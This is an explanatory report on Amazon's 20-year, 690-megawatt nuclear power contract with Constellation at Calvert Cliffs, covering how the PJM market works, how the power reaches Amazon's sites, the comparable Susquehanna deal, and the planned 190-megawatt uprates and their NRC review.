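# Amazon's 690-megawatt nuclear power contract with Constellation at Calvert Cliffs

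## The agreement, the plant and the grid

On 30 September 2026 Constellation Energy announced a contract to sell Amazon 690 megawatts (MW) of electricity for 20 years from Calvert Cliffs, Maryland's only nuclear plant. The plant can already produce 500 MW of that. Constellation expects to add the other 190 MW between 2030 and 2032 through uprates, which are upgrades that let an existing reactor produce more electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). The companies also signed a retail supply agreement, a contract under which a licensed supplier provides electricity to a customer's own sites. It covers Amazon's operations in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale power market across Washington, D.C., and 13 states, including Maryland.

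*Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) dates the announcement of the Amazon deal to 30 September. World Nuclear News covered it on 1 October, as did Betz (2026) in *Amazon locks in nuclear power for 20 years as energy demand surges* and the Baltimore reporters Gardner and Willis (2026) in *Amid AI boom and aided by Amazon, Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant*. Constellation's larger set of agreements with Google followed on 6 October.

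It is less clear when Amazon and Constellation signed the contract. World Nuclear News gives no signing date. Walton wrote on 6 October that Constellation had signed with both Google and Amazon "in the last week", though that may refer to the two announcements. Constellation has signed contracts before without naming every buyer. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed agreements for roughly 920 MW of nuclear power, to start between 2029 and 2032, but its executives named only one customer, Walmart, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Walmart's share was 176 MW, which leaves about 744 MW for the others. Amazon's 690 MW would fit within that remainder, but that does not show the contract was signed in that quarter.

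### The seller and the buyer

Constellation runs the largest fleet of nuclear plants in the United States. It is also a retail supplier with about 2.5 million customer accounts, and it says its customers include 80% of the Fortune 100 (Constellation, 2026). This suits a buyer like Amazon because one company can both sell it a plant's output and supply its buildings.

Constellation also acquired Calpine, a large owner of gas-fired plants, and the US Department of Justice required it to sell some plants as part of an antitrust review. The largest of those sales, according to Business Wire, covers about 4.4 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW) of mostly gas-fired capacity in Delaware and Pennsylvania, for $5 billion before closing adjustments. Both states are in PJM's territory, so the requirement affected the same wholesale market where Calvert Cliffs sells its power.

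Microsoft and Meta signed contracts for power from Constellation's reactors before Amazon did. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, a reactor that had closed for economic reasons. Constellation plans to restart the reactor and return about 835 MW to the grid. At the time, the company described the contract as its largest ever. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 1,121 MW for 20 years from the Clinton plant in Illinois. Constellation (2025) said the agreement would support the plant after a state subsidy funded by Illinois ratepayers expired.

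These contracts differ widely in how much new power they bring. All of Microsoft's power comes from a reactor that was standing idle. The Meta agreement brings uprates of 30 MW, which is small beside 1,121 MW. New power makes up 30 of Walmart's 176 MW, or about 17%, and 190 of Amazon's 690 MW, or about 28%. Amazon's contract therefore falls between these extremes, combining a substantial expansion with a larger purchase of existing output.

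Amazon buys power on this scale mainly for the data centres that run its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It had already arranged a large nuclear purchase in PJM before the Calvert Cliffs deal. In June 2025 the power producer Talen announced that it would supply AWS with up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant for data centres across Pennsylvania, Power Magazine reported. Amazon and other large energy users also pledged in 2025 to support at least tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

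Amazon had once planned to build a data centre campus beside Calvert Cliffs. According to *Amazon abandons plans for data center campus at Calvert Cliffs* (Marlin, 2026), a second-hand summary posted on a forum for nuclear workers, AWS had withdrawn its proposal for the 2.4-million-square-foot campus by early August 2026, soon after voters in a local primary ousted county commissioners who supported the project. If this is right, Amazon gave up the site about two months before Constellation announced the power contract, so the 690 MW is not for a data centre next door.

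### Calvert Cliffs

Constellation owns the entire plant, which stands on about 1,500 acres on the western shore of the Chesapeake Bay, near Lusby. The two units are pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the world. Pumps drive water past the hot fuel at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. That water then heats water in a separate loop, producing steam that turns a turbine.

The units first sent power to the grid in 1975 and 1976. Some sources give other dates because they count from commercial service, when the owner treats a unit as fully in operation. Constellation's fact sheet *Calvert Cliffs Clean Energy Center* (2026) gives those dates as 8 May 1975 for Unit 1 and 1 April 1977 for Unit 2. The current licences expire in 2034 and 2036, and renewing them is among the things Constellation hopes the Amazon contract will make possible.

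Constellation's fact sheet and World Nuclear News both put the plant's capacity at 1,790 MW. Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Refueling Outage Delivers Close to 90 Million in Upgrades* (2026) gives 1,756 MW. Plants often have more than one rating, partly because warm cooling water reduces a unit's output in summer. The 1,790 MW figure is the one to use with the planned 190 MW of uprates, which would raise capacity by just over 10%, to 1,980 MW. Amazon's 690 MW would then be about 35% of the total, leaving Constellation about 1,290 MW to sell to others.

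Calvert Cliffs produces about 40% of the electricity generated in Maryland and, according to World Nuclear News, 80% of the state's clean generation. Nuclear power supplied 39.3% of the state's utility-scale generation in 2025, just behind natural gas at 42.5%. Maryland also imports a lot of power from its neighbours, so the plant covers a smaller share of the electricity Marylanders consume. The plant pays about $21 million a year in property taxes and employs between 750 and a little over 800 people, according to two counts Constellation gave in 2026.

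### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt measures the rate at which a plant produces power or a customer uses it. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount of energy: one megawatt sustained for an hour. The contract's headline number is a rate, and turning it into a yearly amount takes one more assumption, namely how much of the time the plant runs. A year has 8,760 hours. If the 690 MW runs for 95% of them, then

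690 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.95 ≈ 5.7 million MWh a year.

The 95% is a capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. No reactor of this kind averages 100% for long, because operators must shut it down periodically to replace fuel. The 95% figure is slightly high for Calvert Cliffs, which Constellation reports generated 14,515,000 MWh in 2025, a capacity factor of 92.6%. At that rate, 690 MW would yield 5.6 million MWh a year. The difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

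Constellation also says the plant's 2025 output equaled the electricity use of more than 1.3 million homes, or roughly 11 MWh per home. At that rate, Amazon's contract covers as much electricity as half a million homes use in a year.

### Selling energy and selling capacity

The contract is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output.

PJM serves 67 million customers, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026). It owns no power plants but runs auctions in which plants offer electricity for particular hours, and it accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for that hour, adjusted for congestion on the power lines. A nuclear plant has low fuel costs and is hard to turn up and down, so it generally runs at full power and takes whatever price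 results. Gas plants often set that price, so a reactor's income rises and falls with the gas market even though its own costs barely change.

Power plants can earn income from selling energy, priced in dollars per MWh, and from the capacity market, in which PJM holds auctions to pay plants for being available in a future year. Capacity is usually priced in dollars per megawatt-day. At an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt-day, a plant with 100 MW of accepted capacity would earn $3.65 million over a year, in addition to anything it earned from generating. Some gas turbines run for only a few hot afternoons and get most of their income from capacity payments. A reactor runs nearly all the time, so it normally earns more from energy sales than from capacity payments.

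A plant can also sell environmental attributes, meaning the right to claim that the power came from an emissions-free source. A buyer may take any or all of these products, but a company that buys only the attributes gets no electricity. Walmart's contract with Constellation covers all of them. Walmart (2026) said it would buy energy, environmental attributes and capacity from the Dresden plant in Illinois over two 15-year terms.

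A PPA replaces some of the uncertainty of these markets with terms agreed in advance. Constellation has to pay for new equipment years before it can sell the extra output, and Calvert Cliffs may close in the mid-2030s unless the company decides that running it for another 20 years is worth the expense. Constellation said that Amazon's commitment would help give it the "revenue certainty" to renew the licences. A company announcing a contract has an incentive to stress how much depends on it. Still, an investor who knows the terms on which a large customer will buy power for 20 years faces less risk than one who has to guess at gas prices in 2045.

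### Why data centres want power day and night

Most electricity use follows people's habits and the weather. In PJM's territory it climbs on hot afternoons, when air conditioners run, and falls overnight. Data centres, however, run their servers and cooling systems around the clock. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh in a year, far more than a group of homes and shops whose demand peaks at 100 MW but is near that peak for only a few hours of the year.

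Apart from outages, a reactor's output is nearly constant, like a data centre's electricity use. A solar farm with the same 690 MW rating and a capacity factor of 20%, a plausible figure for the mid-Atlantic, would produce about 1.2 million MWh a year and none of it at night. World Nuclear News attributes technology companies' interest in nuclear power to their need for reliable low-carbon power at all hours. A data centre on the public grid can keep its servers running at night without a nuclear contract, because PJM supplies it from whatever plants are operating. But with a nuclear contract, the hours in which the company buys carbon-free power more closely match the hours in which it uses electricity.

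The growth of such customers has quickly changed PJM's expectations. PJM publishes a long-term forecast each January. Its *Load Forecast Report* (2026), which covers the next 20 years, projects that the summer peak, the highest demand of the season, will grow by 3.6% a year for ten years and reach about 222,000 MW in 2036. That is an increase of about 66,000 MW, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. In 2021 PJM forecast growth of only 0.3% a year. The record summer peak, set in 2006, was about 165,000 MW, according to PJM's annual report on 2025.

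Data centres account for much of the change. PJM's annual report projects that their demand will grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. Because they run constantly, they increase the total energy PJM must supply faster than they increase peak demand. S&P Global (2026) identifies the same pattern in its own projections for the region.

These are forecasts, and developers do not build every data centre they propose. PJM vetted planned projects more strictly for the 2026 edition and also revised its assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. These changes cut the expected summer peak by about 4 GW for 2027 and 4.4 GW for 2028, according to Utility Dive. Even after the cut, PJM expected to fall about 2.6 GW short of its target for spare capacity in the 2027 capacity year. Slides from PJM (2026) show, however, that its forecast of 20-year growth rose from 2.0% a year in the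 2025 edition to 2.4%. The slides also show the gap between the two forecasts narrowing from 2.7% in 2029 to 0.9% in 2031. Constellation plans to bring its 190 MW into service at about that time, when the stricter vetting makes little difference to how much power PJM expects to need.

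## What Amazon is buying and how the power reaches it

Constellation describes the contract as an agreement for "690 MW of power, inclusive of the additional power" from the uprates, which the company puts at approximately 190 MW. It gives no separate figure for existing output, so the 500 MW is 690 minus 190 and is only as exact as the 190 MW figure. If the finished uprates came to 180 MW and the total stayed at 690 MW, existing output would have to supply 510 MW.

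| Part of the contract | Share of today's 1,790 MW | Share of about 1,980 MW after the uprates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW of existing output | 28% | 25% |
| 190 MW of new capacity | 11% | 10% |
| 690 MW in total | 39% | 35% |

The 39% only indicates scale, because 190 MW of the 690 MW will come from capacity Constellation has not yet added.

Amazon is buying all of the planned expansion. Constellation proposed uprates of 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in November 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation considering doubling Calvert Cliffs nuclear capacity*, and the contract contains the same figure. So the uprates will not add to the 1,290 MW Constellation has left to sell to others.

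The split between new and existing power is a matter of accounting. A meter at each unit records only the total output, and the electricity added by the uprates is physically the same as the rest.

It is unclear from Constellation's summary whether Amazon bought a constant 690 MW or a fixed percentage of the plant's output. Power companies write contracts of both kinds, and the difference matters when a reactor stops for refuelling. After the uprates, each unit should produce roughly 990 MW, assuming Constellation divides the increase about evenly. If Amazon bought a constant 690 MW, one running unit could cover all of it, provided Amazon had first call on the plant's output, and the total would be about 6.0 million MWh a year. If Amazon bought a fixed percentage, it would receive only about 345 MW while one unit was shut, and about 5.6 million MWh a year at the plant's 2025 capacity factor.

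### Terms the companies have left out

Neither Constellation's summary nor World Nuclear News's account of its press release includes a price. Companies often keep the price of such contracts private, and Constellation had a particular reason to do so because it announced its agreement with Google six days later. A seller with several large buyers does not usually want each of them to know what the others paid.

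The start date is also undisclosed, although Constellation has published start dates for other customers. Constellation (2025) announced at signing that Meta's purchase from the Clinton plant would begin in June 2027. Walmart's two terms begin in 2029 and 2030. If Amazon's contract was among those Constellation signed in the second quarter of 2026, it starts between 2029 and 2032, the range Nuclear News reported for all of them.

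Without a start date, it is unclear whether Amazon will receive any of the 500 MW before 2030. The reactors can already produce that power, so Constellation has no technical reason to wait for the uprates, but it may have commercial reasons, such as existing commitments to sell the same output. At the plant's 2025 capacity factor, 500 MW supplies about 4.1 million MWh a year, so starting in 2028 rather than 2030 would give Amazon about 8 million MWh over those two years.

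The contract depends on licence renewal whenever it starts. Even if the 20-year term had begun on the day of the announcement, it would run until September 2046, but the later of the plant's two licences expires in 2036. Renewal for another 20 years would let the units run until 2054 and 2056, long enough for a contract starting as late as 2034. Constellation does not explain in its summary what happens to Amazon's purchase if the regulator refuses or delays a renewal.

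It also does not list the products Amazon is buying, although Constellation did so for Walmart. Amazon's purchase probably includes the environmental attributes. Kerry Person, a vice president at AWS, presented the agreement as part of the company's commitment to "investing in carbon-free energy", and Amazon could not properly count the output towards that commitment if Constellation sold the attributes to someone else. Whether the purchase includes capacity is harder to guess. If it does, Amazon gets the plant's capacity payments, or their value; otherwise, Constellation keeps them on top of the contract price.

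It is also unclear what happens if the uprates, which Constellation has yet to build, fall short. If they deliver 150 MW instead of 190 MW, the contract might shrink to 650 MW, and Amazon would have to buy the other 40 MW elsewhere at the going price. Constellation might instead have to supply the 40 MW from the plant's existing output, so Amazon would still receive 690 MW but less of it would be new. Constellation could also owe Amazon money. The same possibilities apply if the work runs late. If all 190 MW were delayed by a year, the plant would produce about 1.5 million MWh less than planned.

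These terms determine how much of the construction risk Amazon has accepted. A promise to buy new output if it becomes available would assure Constellation of a customer but leave it with the cost of overruns and delays. Amazon would take on more of the risk if it agreed to pay a higher price for the existing 500 MW during construction. Either arrangement would fit Constellation's description of the contract as providing "revenue certainty".

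### From the reactors to Amazon's sites

Calvert Cliffs will keep feeding the public grid. Its generators send power through the plant's switchyard onto high-voltage lines, where it mixes with the output of other plants in the region. PJM credits Constellation for each hour's generation at the wholesale price for the plant's location.

The PPA then changes who gains or loses from that price. The sale could be physical or financial. In a physical sale, Constellation transfers the energy to Amazon within PJM's accounts, and Amazon uses it to cover what its sites consume. In a financial sale, Constellation sells the energy to the market, and one company pays the other the difference between the market price and their agreed price.

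At a hypothetical contract price of $60 per MWh, Constellation ends up with $60 whether the market price is higher or lower. In an hour when the market price is $45, Constellation receives $45 from PJM and $15 from Amazon. When the market price is $75, it receives $75 from PJM and pays $15 to Amazon. The payments Amazon receives in expensive hours offset the higher cost of the electricity Amazon uses.

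The retail supply agreement covers the supply of electricity to data centres, which none of the above does by itself. The agreement supports Amazon's operations in PJM, and World Nuclear News quotes Constellation as calling it "related" to the PPA. At each site the agreement covers, Amazon draws electricity from the local utility's wires. Constellation, as the retail supplier, buys that electricity from PJM and bills Amazon for it. The utility maintains the wires and charges for delivery.

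Like every retail supplier in PJM, Constellation must also pay for enough capacity to cover its customers' share of peak demand. Suppliers normally recover this cost from their customers. If Amazon's PPA includes capacity from Calvert Cliffs, Constellation can use the value of that capacity to offset the charge. If it does not, Amazon pays for capacity through its retail bill like other customers.

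The amounts under the two agreements need not match. If Amazon's sites used 800 MW in an hour when its share of the plant was producing 690 MW, Constellation would buy the other 110 MW from the market. If they used 600 MW, the surplus 90 MW would go to other customers. Constellation has not published the retail agreement's volume, length or list of sites, so that agreement may cover much more or much less electricity than the PPA.

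Prices also differ by location. When the lines into an area are full, PJM has to run more expensive plants inside it, which raises the price there above the price elsewhere. If energy cost $5 per MWh more at Amazon's sites than at Calvert Cliffs, the difference would be about $28 million a year on 5.6 million MWh. The buyer bears that cost if the contract sets the price at the plant, and the seller bears it if the contract sets the price at the buyer's sites. Constellation is both a generator and a retailer, so it is well placed to offer the second kind of contract for a fee.

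Constellation has combined nuclear power with retail supply before. Under a 10-year contract with the General Services Administration, which buys services for US federal agencies, it agreed to supply over 13 agencies with more than 1 million MWh a year, starting in 2025. Its retail subsidiaries supply the power, part of which comes from uprates. Amazon's arrangement has the same elements on a larger scale, but separate agreements cover the plant's output and the supply to Amazon's sites.

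### Where Constellation can supply Amazon

PJM's territory is a single wholesale market, but each state sets its own rules for retail sales. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* lists the 13 states that lie wholly or partly inside it. Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., let large customers choose a competitive supplier. Michigan does too, but caps these sales at about a tenth of each utility's total. Indiana, Kentucky, North Carolina, Tennessee and West Virginia generally reserve retail sales for the local utility.

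Virginia matters most to Amazon's agreement because it has the largest concentration of data centres in the country. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected data centres and other large users to add more than 10,500 MW of peak demand by 2034 in the zone served by Dominion, the state's largest utility. According to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, the equivalent figure for PPL's zone in Pennsylvania was about 1,800 MW.

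Virginia allows competitive electricity supply only within limits. Its law has long let a customer leave the local utility's supply if its peak demand in the previous year was above 5 MW but no more than 1% of the utility's peak. Many data centres fall within that range. A customer that leaves must normally give five years' notice before returning to the utility's regulated rates. A company has to be fairly confident in its new supplier to accept that, and a 20-year relationship with the owner of a nuclear fleet may provide some of that confidence.

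Constellation could lawfully supply at least some of Amazon's Virginia sites, but its reference to "Amazon operations" in PJM does not establish that it will. Where state law rules out competitive supply, Amazon can keep buying from the local utility and still use the PPA as a hedge against wholesale prices, if the PPA permits financial settlement. It can also count the plant's emissions-free output against its electricity use there, if it has bought the environmental attributes.

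Microsoft describes its own purchase similarly. Under its agreement with Constellation for the Three Mile Island restart, Microsoft buys energy to help "match" the power its data centres in PJM use, according to Business Wire. "Match" is accurate because electricity divides among all the available paths on a network, so nobody can direct a particular reactor's output to a particular building. A company can instead pay for a quantity of generation and compare it with the quantity it consumes.

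### Why no line runs from the plant to a data centre

Amazon's contract is for front-of-the-meter supply, in which power travels over the public grid. The meter records what a plant delivers to that grid. In behind-the-meter supply, a customer beside the plant takes its power before it reaches the meter. That power never enters the wider market, and the customer may avoid some of the charges that pay for transmission lines.

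A data centre beside a reactor can therefore save money. It may also open sooner, because it does not have to wait for a utility to build new lines to it. But it relies on only one or two reactors, and when one stops it needs power from somewhere else, usually the grid. Opponents of these arrangements argue that the customer then benefits from a network it has not fully paid for.

Amazon has reportedly dropped its plan for a campus next to Calvert Cliffs. Its other data centres in PJM are spread over several states, and a private line from the plant to each would be extremely expensive. Private lines would also be less reliable than the grid, which can keep a site running when any single plant fails.

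Constellation had earlier filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, about PJM's lack of clear rules for supplying customers beside power plants. By late 2025, the company was concentrating on front-of-the-meter contracts, according to StatementDog's *Constellation Energy Corp (CEG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, which includes a Chinese-language summary of Constellation's third-quarter call with investors. Executives said a deal was close to completion but still needed internal approval from the customer, which the summary does not name.

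### Amazon's earlier contract at Susquehanna

Amazon had already learned how difficult behind-the-meter supply could be. In 2024 Talen sold AWS a data centre campus beside its Susquehanna plant. The campus was connected directly to the plant and had room to grow to 960 MW. The plant's existing grid connection agreement allowed the campus to take 300 MW. To supply more, Talen needed FERC to approve an amendment, which PJM filed on its behalf. The amendment would have raised the limit to 480 MW and made a later increase to 960 MW possible.

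Two large utility companies, AEP and Exelon, objected that big customers could use the model to avoid costs that other grid users would then have to bear. In November 2024 FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one. Power Magazine reported that the commission concluded PJM had not justified departing from its established transmission rules. The decision applied to the expansion and left the 300 MW arrangement in place.

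FERC opened a broader review in February 2025 that included Constellation's complaint. PJM responded that its rules were adequate but could be clearer, and that they already permitted three arrangements. A data centre could connect to the grid separately from the plant, as an ordinary customer does, share the plant's connection but have its own meter, or take power behind the meter. Trade groups for power producers disagreed and wanted FERC to push for changes within 90 days. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses, was more worried that data centres would use the grid for backup without paying for it.

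In June 2025, without waiting for the outcome, Talen and Amazon announced a new 17-year contract worth $18 billion. The plant would send its power to the grid, the utility PPL would deliver it, and Talen would become Amazon's licensed retail supplier. Amazon would pay the usual transmission and distribution charges, which addressed the main objection to the earlier plan. The companies planned to switch in spring 2026, when Susquehanna was due to refuel and the transmission connections could be rearranged.

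The new arrangement also lets Amazon buy far more power. Deliveries rise in stages, to between 840 and 1,200 MW by 2029 and between 1,680 and 1,920 MW by 2032. The upper figure of 1,920 MW is twice what the expanded plan allowed at a single campus, but Talen can now supply any AWS site in Pennsylvania, so Amazon can build several campuses at once and divide the power among them. Amazon also gave up an option to limit its purchase to 480 MW.

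Talen has disclosed more than Constellation about who bears which risks. Amazon must take minimum amounts of power that increase until 2032. If it builds its data centres too slowly to use that much, and the market price is below the contract price, it pays Talen the difference, up to a cap. If a reactor stops, Talen can supply energy from its other plants, but its chief executive, Mac McFarland, told investors that the carbon-free part of the product has to come from Susquehanna. During an outage, Amazon would therefore keep its power supply but lose some of the carbon-free energy it is paying for.

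Constellation could offer Amazon similar protection because it owns many other reactors and, since buying Calpine, many gas plants. Replacement power from another reactor would be emissions-free. Constellation also doesn't say in its summary whether the Calvert Cliffs contract allows such substitution.

Amazon is also buying a larger share of Susquehanna than of Calvert Cliffs. Susquehanna has a capacity of 2,476 MW, of which Talen owns 90%, or about 2,230 MW. At its full size, Amazon's contract would take about 86% of Talen's share, compared with 35% of an expanded Calvert Cliffs. But the Susquehanna contract does not commit Talen to add any capacity. Talen and Amazon agreed only to study uprates there and to explore building small reactors in Pennsylvania, which McFarland placed 11 to 15 years away. Amazon is buying about a third as much power from Calvert Cliffs, but Constellation has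 given a size and a date for the capacity it plans to add there.

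## How Constellation will add 190 megawatts and extend the plant's life

Constellation expects to add 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs without building another reactor, a 10.6% increase over today's 1,790 MW. An owner can get more electricity from a nuclear unit by producing more heat in the core, converting more of that heat into electricity, or measuring the heat more precisely so that the unit can run closer to its safety limits.

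### Where the extra electricity comes from

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, limits how much heat each core may produce. At Calvert Cliffs the limit is 2,737 megawatts of heat (thermal megawatts, or MWt) per unit, according to the NRC's *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1* and *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 2*. The two cores' combined limit is 5,474 MWt. The plant turns about 33% of its heat into electricity, and most of the rest goes into the Chesapeake Bay as warm water.

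Operators produce more heat by loading slightly more enriched uranium or replacing a larger share of the fuel at each refuelling, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*. The extra heat makes more steam, and the pipes, pumps, valves, heat exchangers, turbine, generator and transformers must all be able to handle the increase. The owner must also show that the plant would stay safe in an accident. This gets harder as power rises, because fuel that has run at higher power gives off more heat after the reactor shuts down.

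A better turbine gets more energy out of the same steam. An owner can fit new blades or replace the whole turbine to raise the plant's electrical capacity without changing how much heat the core produces or is licensed to produce.

Better measurement helps because operators cannot read a core's heat output directly and must calculate it, mainly from the flow of water into the steam generators. Any error in the flow reading carries over into the result, so safety analyses have traditionally assumed that the core is running 2% above its licensed limit. For a unit with a limit of 2,700 MWt, that means analysing accidents at 2,754 MWt. If ultrasonic flow meters reduce the possible error to 0.6%, the unit can run at 2,737 MWt and, even with that error, stay within the 2,754 MWt already analysed.

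Calvert Cliffs appears to have already used this option. Power Magazine once reported that a request to raise both units' heat output by 1.4% was awaiting NRC approval, and the current limit of 2,737 MWt is 1.4% above 2,700 MWt.

The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* divides uprates into three classes.

| Class | Usual size | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Less than 2% | More precise flow meters |
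| Stretch | Up to about 7% | New instrument settings, no major changes to the plant |
| Extended | Above a stretch uprate; the NRC has approved up to 20% | New high-pressure turbines, pumps and motors, generators or transformers |

These percentages refer to licensed heat output, so the 10.6% gain in electricity is not enough on its own to determine the Calvert Cliffs project's class. The heat increase Constellation needs depends on how much its turbines and generators improve.

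| Extra electricity from the same heat | Extra heat needed for 190 MW | New limit per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | about 3,030 MWt |
| 2% | 8.4% | about 2,970 MWt |
| 4% | 6.4% | about 2,910 MWt |

Only the last case is small enough to be a stretch uprate. Better turbines could not supply the whole 190 MW, because the plant would have to convert more than 36% of its heat into electricity, well above what reactors of this age achieve.

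An extended uprate is the most likely, partly because Calvert Cliffs has already had a stretch uprate too. In 1977 the NRC let each of its two units produce 140 MWt more heat, an increase of 5.5%, according to *Approved Power Uprates (1977-2021)*, a list from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's US trade association. A new limit of 3,030 MWt would be about 18% above each unit's original limit.

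That would be a large increase, but it has a close precedent at St. Lucie in Florida. The two reactors there were also made by Combustion Engineering and received the same 140 MWt stretch uprates in the 1980s. In 2012 the NRC approved extended uprates that took both of them to 3,020 MWt. Constellation would therefore be asking to run Calvert Cliffs at roughly the power level at which St. Lucie has run for more than a decade.

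### The work and the filings so far

Constellation has not published a list of the equipment it will install for the uprates, but in February 2025 it announced about $100 million of work on electrical systems and other equipment, meant to allow both licence renewal and higher output (Constellation, 2025). It was also spending $68 million on 24 circuit breakers for the substation. Its preliminary analysis at the time suggested that output could rise by roughly 10%.

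Unit 1 received more new equipment during a 27-day refuelling outage in early 2026, including a $4.8 million, 151-ton transformer and $14.9 million in electrical upgrades. Constellation described these as reliability investments and did not tie them to the uprates. Extended uprates often require new transformers, but a 50-year-old plant needs them anyway.

Much of the remaining work will have to wait for refuelling outages, because crews can replace a turbine only when it is shut down. The plant has an outage every spring, and Constellation said the 2026 work would keep Unit 1 running for the next 24 months. Unit 1 should therefore refuel in 2028, 2030 and 2032, and Unit 2 in 2027, 2029 and 2031. Constellation can spread the installation over several of these outages and raise the power after the last one, when the new fuel is in place.

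Constellation needs the NRC to amend both units' licences before it can raise the heat output. The public has 30 days to comment on such a request and 60 days to ask for a hearing. NRC staff check the owner's accident analyses and publish a safety evaluation. For an extended uprate, they usually also publish a draft environmental assessment for comment. A hearing doesn't necessarily delay the project, because the staff can authorise an uprate while the hearing is under way.

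It is unclear how far Constellation has got with the uprates. The NRC (2026) scheduled a closed meeting for 14 May 2026 at which Constellation would describe a planned licence amendment for both units. The notice does not state what the amendment would change, and the NRC closed the meeting to protect commercial information. Constellation's slides for an earlier meeting in December 2025, *Calvert Cliffs Loss of Load Technical Specification Function License Amendment Request* (2025), cover a narrower topic, a protective function for when the turbine suddenly stops taking steam. That amendment may be unrelated to the uprates.

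The best clue to the filing date is the NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, last updated in March 2026. It lists 12 planned applications from Constellation, counted by unit, without naming the plants. Five are for extended uprates and seven are for measurement uprates. Constellation plans to file two of the extended applications in the last quarter of 2027 and one each in the last quarters of 2026, 2028 and 2030. Owners of twin units generally apply for both at once, so the 2027 pair fits Calvert Cliffs best, though it could be two units at different plants.

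### Whether 2030 to 2032 is realistic

If Constellation applies in late 2027 and the NRC takes no longer than usual, the company would have approval by about April 2029, a year before Unit 1's 2030 outage. Nuclear Engineering International's *New plant from old*, written when the NRC had approved 105 uprates, put the usual time for a decision on a stretch or extended uprate at 12 to 16 months. An application in late 2028 would probably come too late for the 2030 outage but in time for the next two.

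Unit 2 has less room for delay because its only refuelling outage between 2030 and 2032 is in 2031. Constellation could install equipment in 2029 and finish in 2031, but if it misses the 2031 outage, the next opportunity is in 2033. Delaying one unit's 95 MW by two years would lose as much output as delaying the full 190 MW by one year.

By January 2022 the NRC had approved 171 uprates, adding about 8,030 MW of electrical capacity, an average of 47 MW each. Constellation plans to add about twice that average at each unit. The size is a reason for caution, but the technology is familiar and many larger uprates have worked.

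Some uprate reviews took far longer than 16 months. The owner of the Monticello plant in Minnesota applied for an extended uprate in 2008 and received approval in 2013, after a long dispute over how to analyse the pressure inside the containment building during an accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority first applied to uprate its Browns Ferry reactors in 2004, later withdrew the request, and got approval for a new one in 2017. Both plants have boiling water reactors, and the containment question that delayed them matters less for a design like Calvert Cliffs'. But a five-year review starting in late 2027 would last until the end of 2032, after the last outage in Constellation's window.

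Even an approved uprate can fail. In January 2004 the NRC allowed the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to go from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt based on new flow meters. Westinghouse then told the owner that the meters might be too inaccurate, and by May the owner had asked to return to the old limit, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That problem was specific to measurement uprates, and the increase was only 24 MWt.

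A more relevant case for Constellation involves two plants it now owns, LaSalle in Illinois and Limerick in Pennsylvania. In 2013, Exelon, which then owned both, canceled extended uprates there because power prices were too low to justify the cost. The contract with Amazon removes much of the risk of low prices at Calvert Cliffs. The remaining risks are mostly in engineering, the supply of large components and the NRC's workload.

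The NRC's workload is growing quickly. In its March 2026 list, the agency expected applications for 3 units in 2026 and 16 in 2027. The expected dates also change. In an earlier list, the NRC expected the owner of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas to apply in the third quarter of 2026, but the March list gave the second quarter of 2027.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, also requires the NRC to shorten its reviews. In December 2025, NRC staff and industry representatives spent two days discussing how to speed up uprate applications, using the plans for two plants as test cases, according to NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*.

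Constellation looks likely to add some capacity by 2031, and the full 190 MW looks achievable by the end of 2032. But meeting the 2032 date depends heavily on a single outage at Unit 2, and projects of this kind often run late.

### What the $3 billion covers

According to World Nuclear News, Constellation said the Amazon agreement would allow $3 billion of investment at the plant. The company has not broken this figure down. The uprates probably account for only part of it, because Constellation also wants to run the plant for another 20 years, which requires separate spending.

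The investment figure has grown a great deal since February 2025, when Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, spoke of an opportunity for "hundreds of millions of dollars of additional investment" at Calvert Cliffs. The company already expected a gain of about 10% then, so the later figure must reflect a broader set of projects, higher costs or both.

Constellation's other spending gives a rough idea of what parts of the project might cost. The company put the cost of relicensing Clinton, which has one reactor, and Dresden, which has two, at more than $370 million, including equipment. At the same rate, Calvert Cliffs' two reactors would cost about $250 million. Constellation also spent nearly $90 million on equipment during the 2026 outage. Six more outages at that price, from 2027 to 2032, would cost about $540 million, though Constellation may not count such work in the project's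 cost.

That would leave about $2.2 billion for the uprates and for replacing large components that have to last into the 2050s. For comparison, Constellation announced an $800 million uprate project in 2023 for the Braidwood and Byron plants in Illinois, according to Business Wire. That project covers four reactors but adds only about 135 MW.

The uprates and the life extension also overlap. If Constellation replaces a worn generator with a larger one, the purchase serves both purposes, and any division of the cost between them is arbitrary. Comparisons of the price of new nuclear capacity at different plants therefore depend partly on how such costs are divided.

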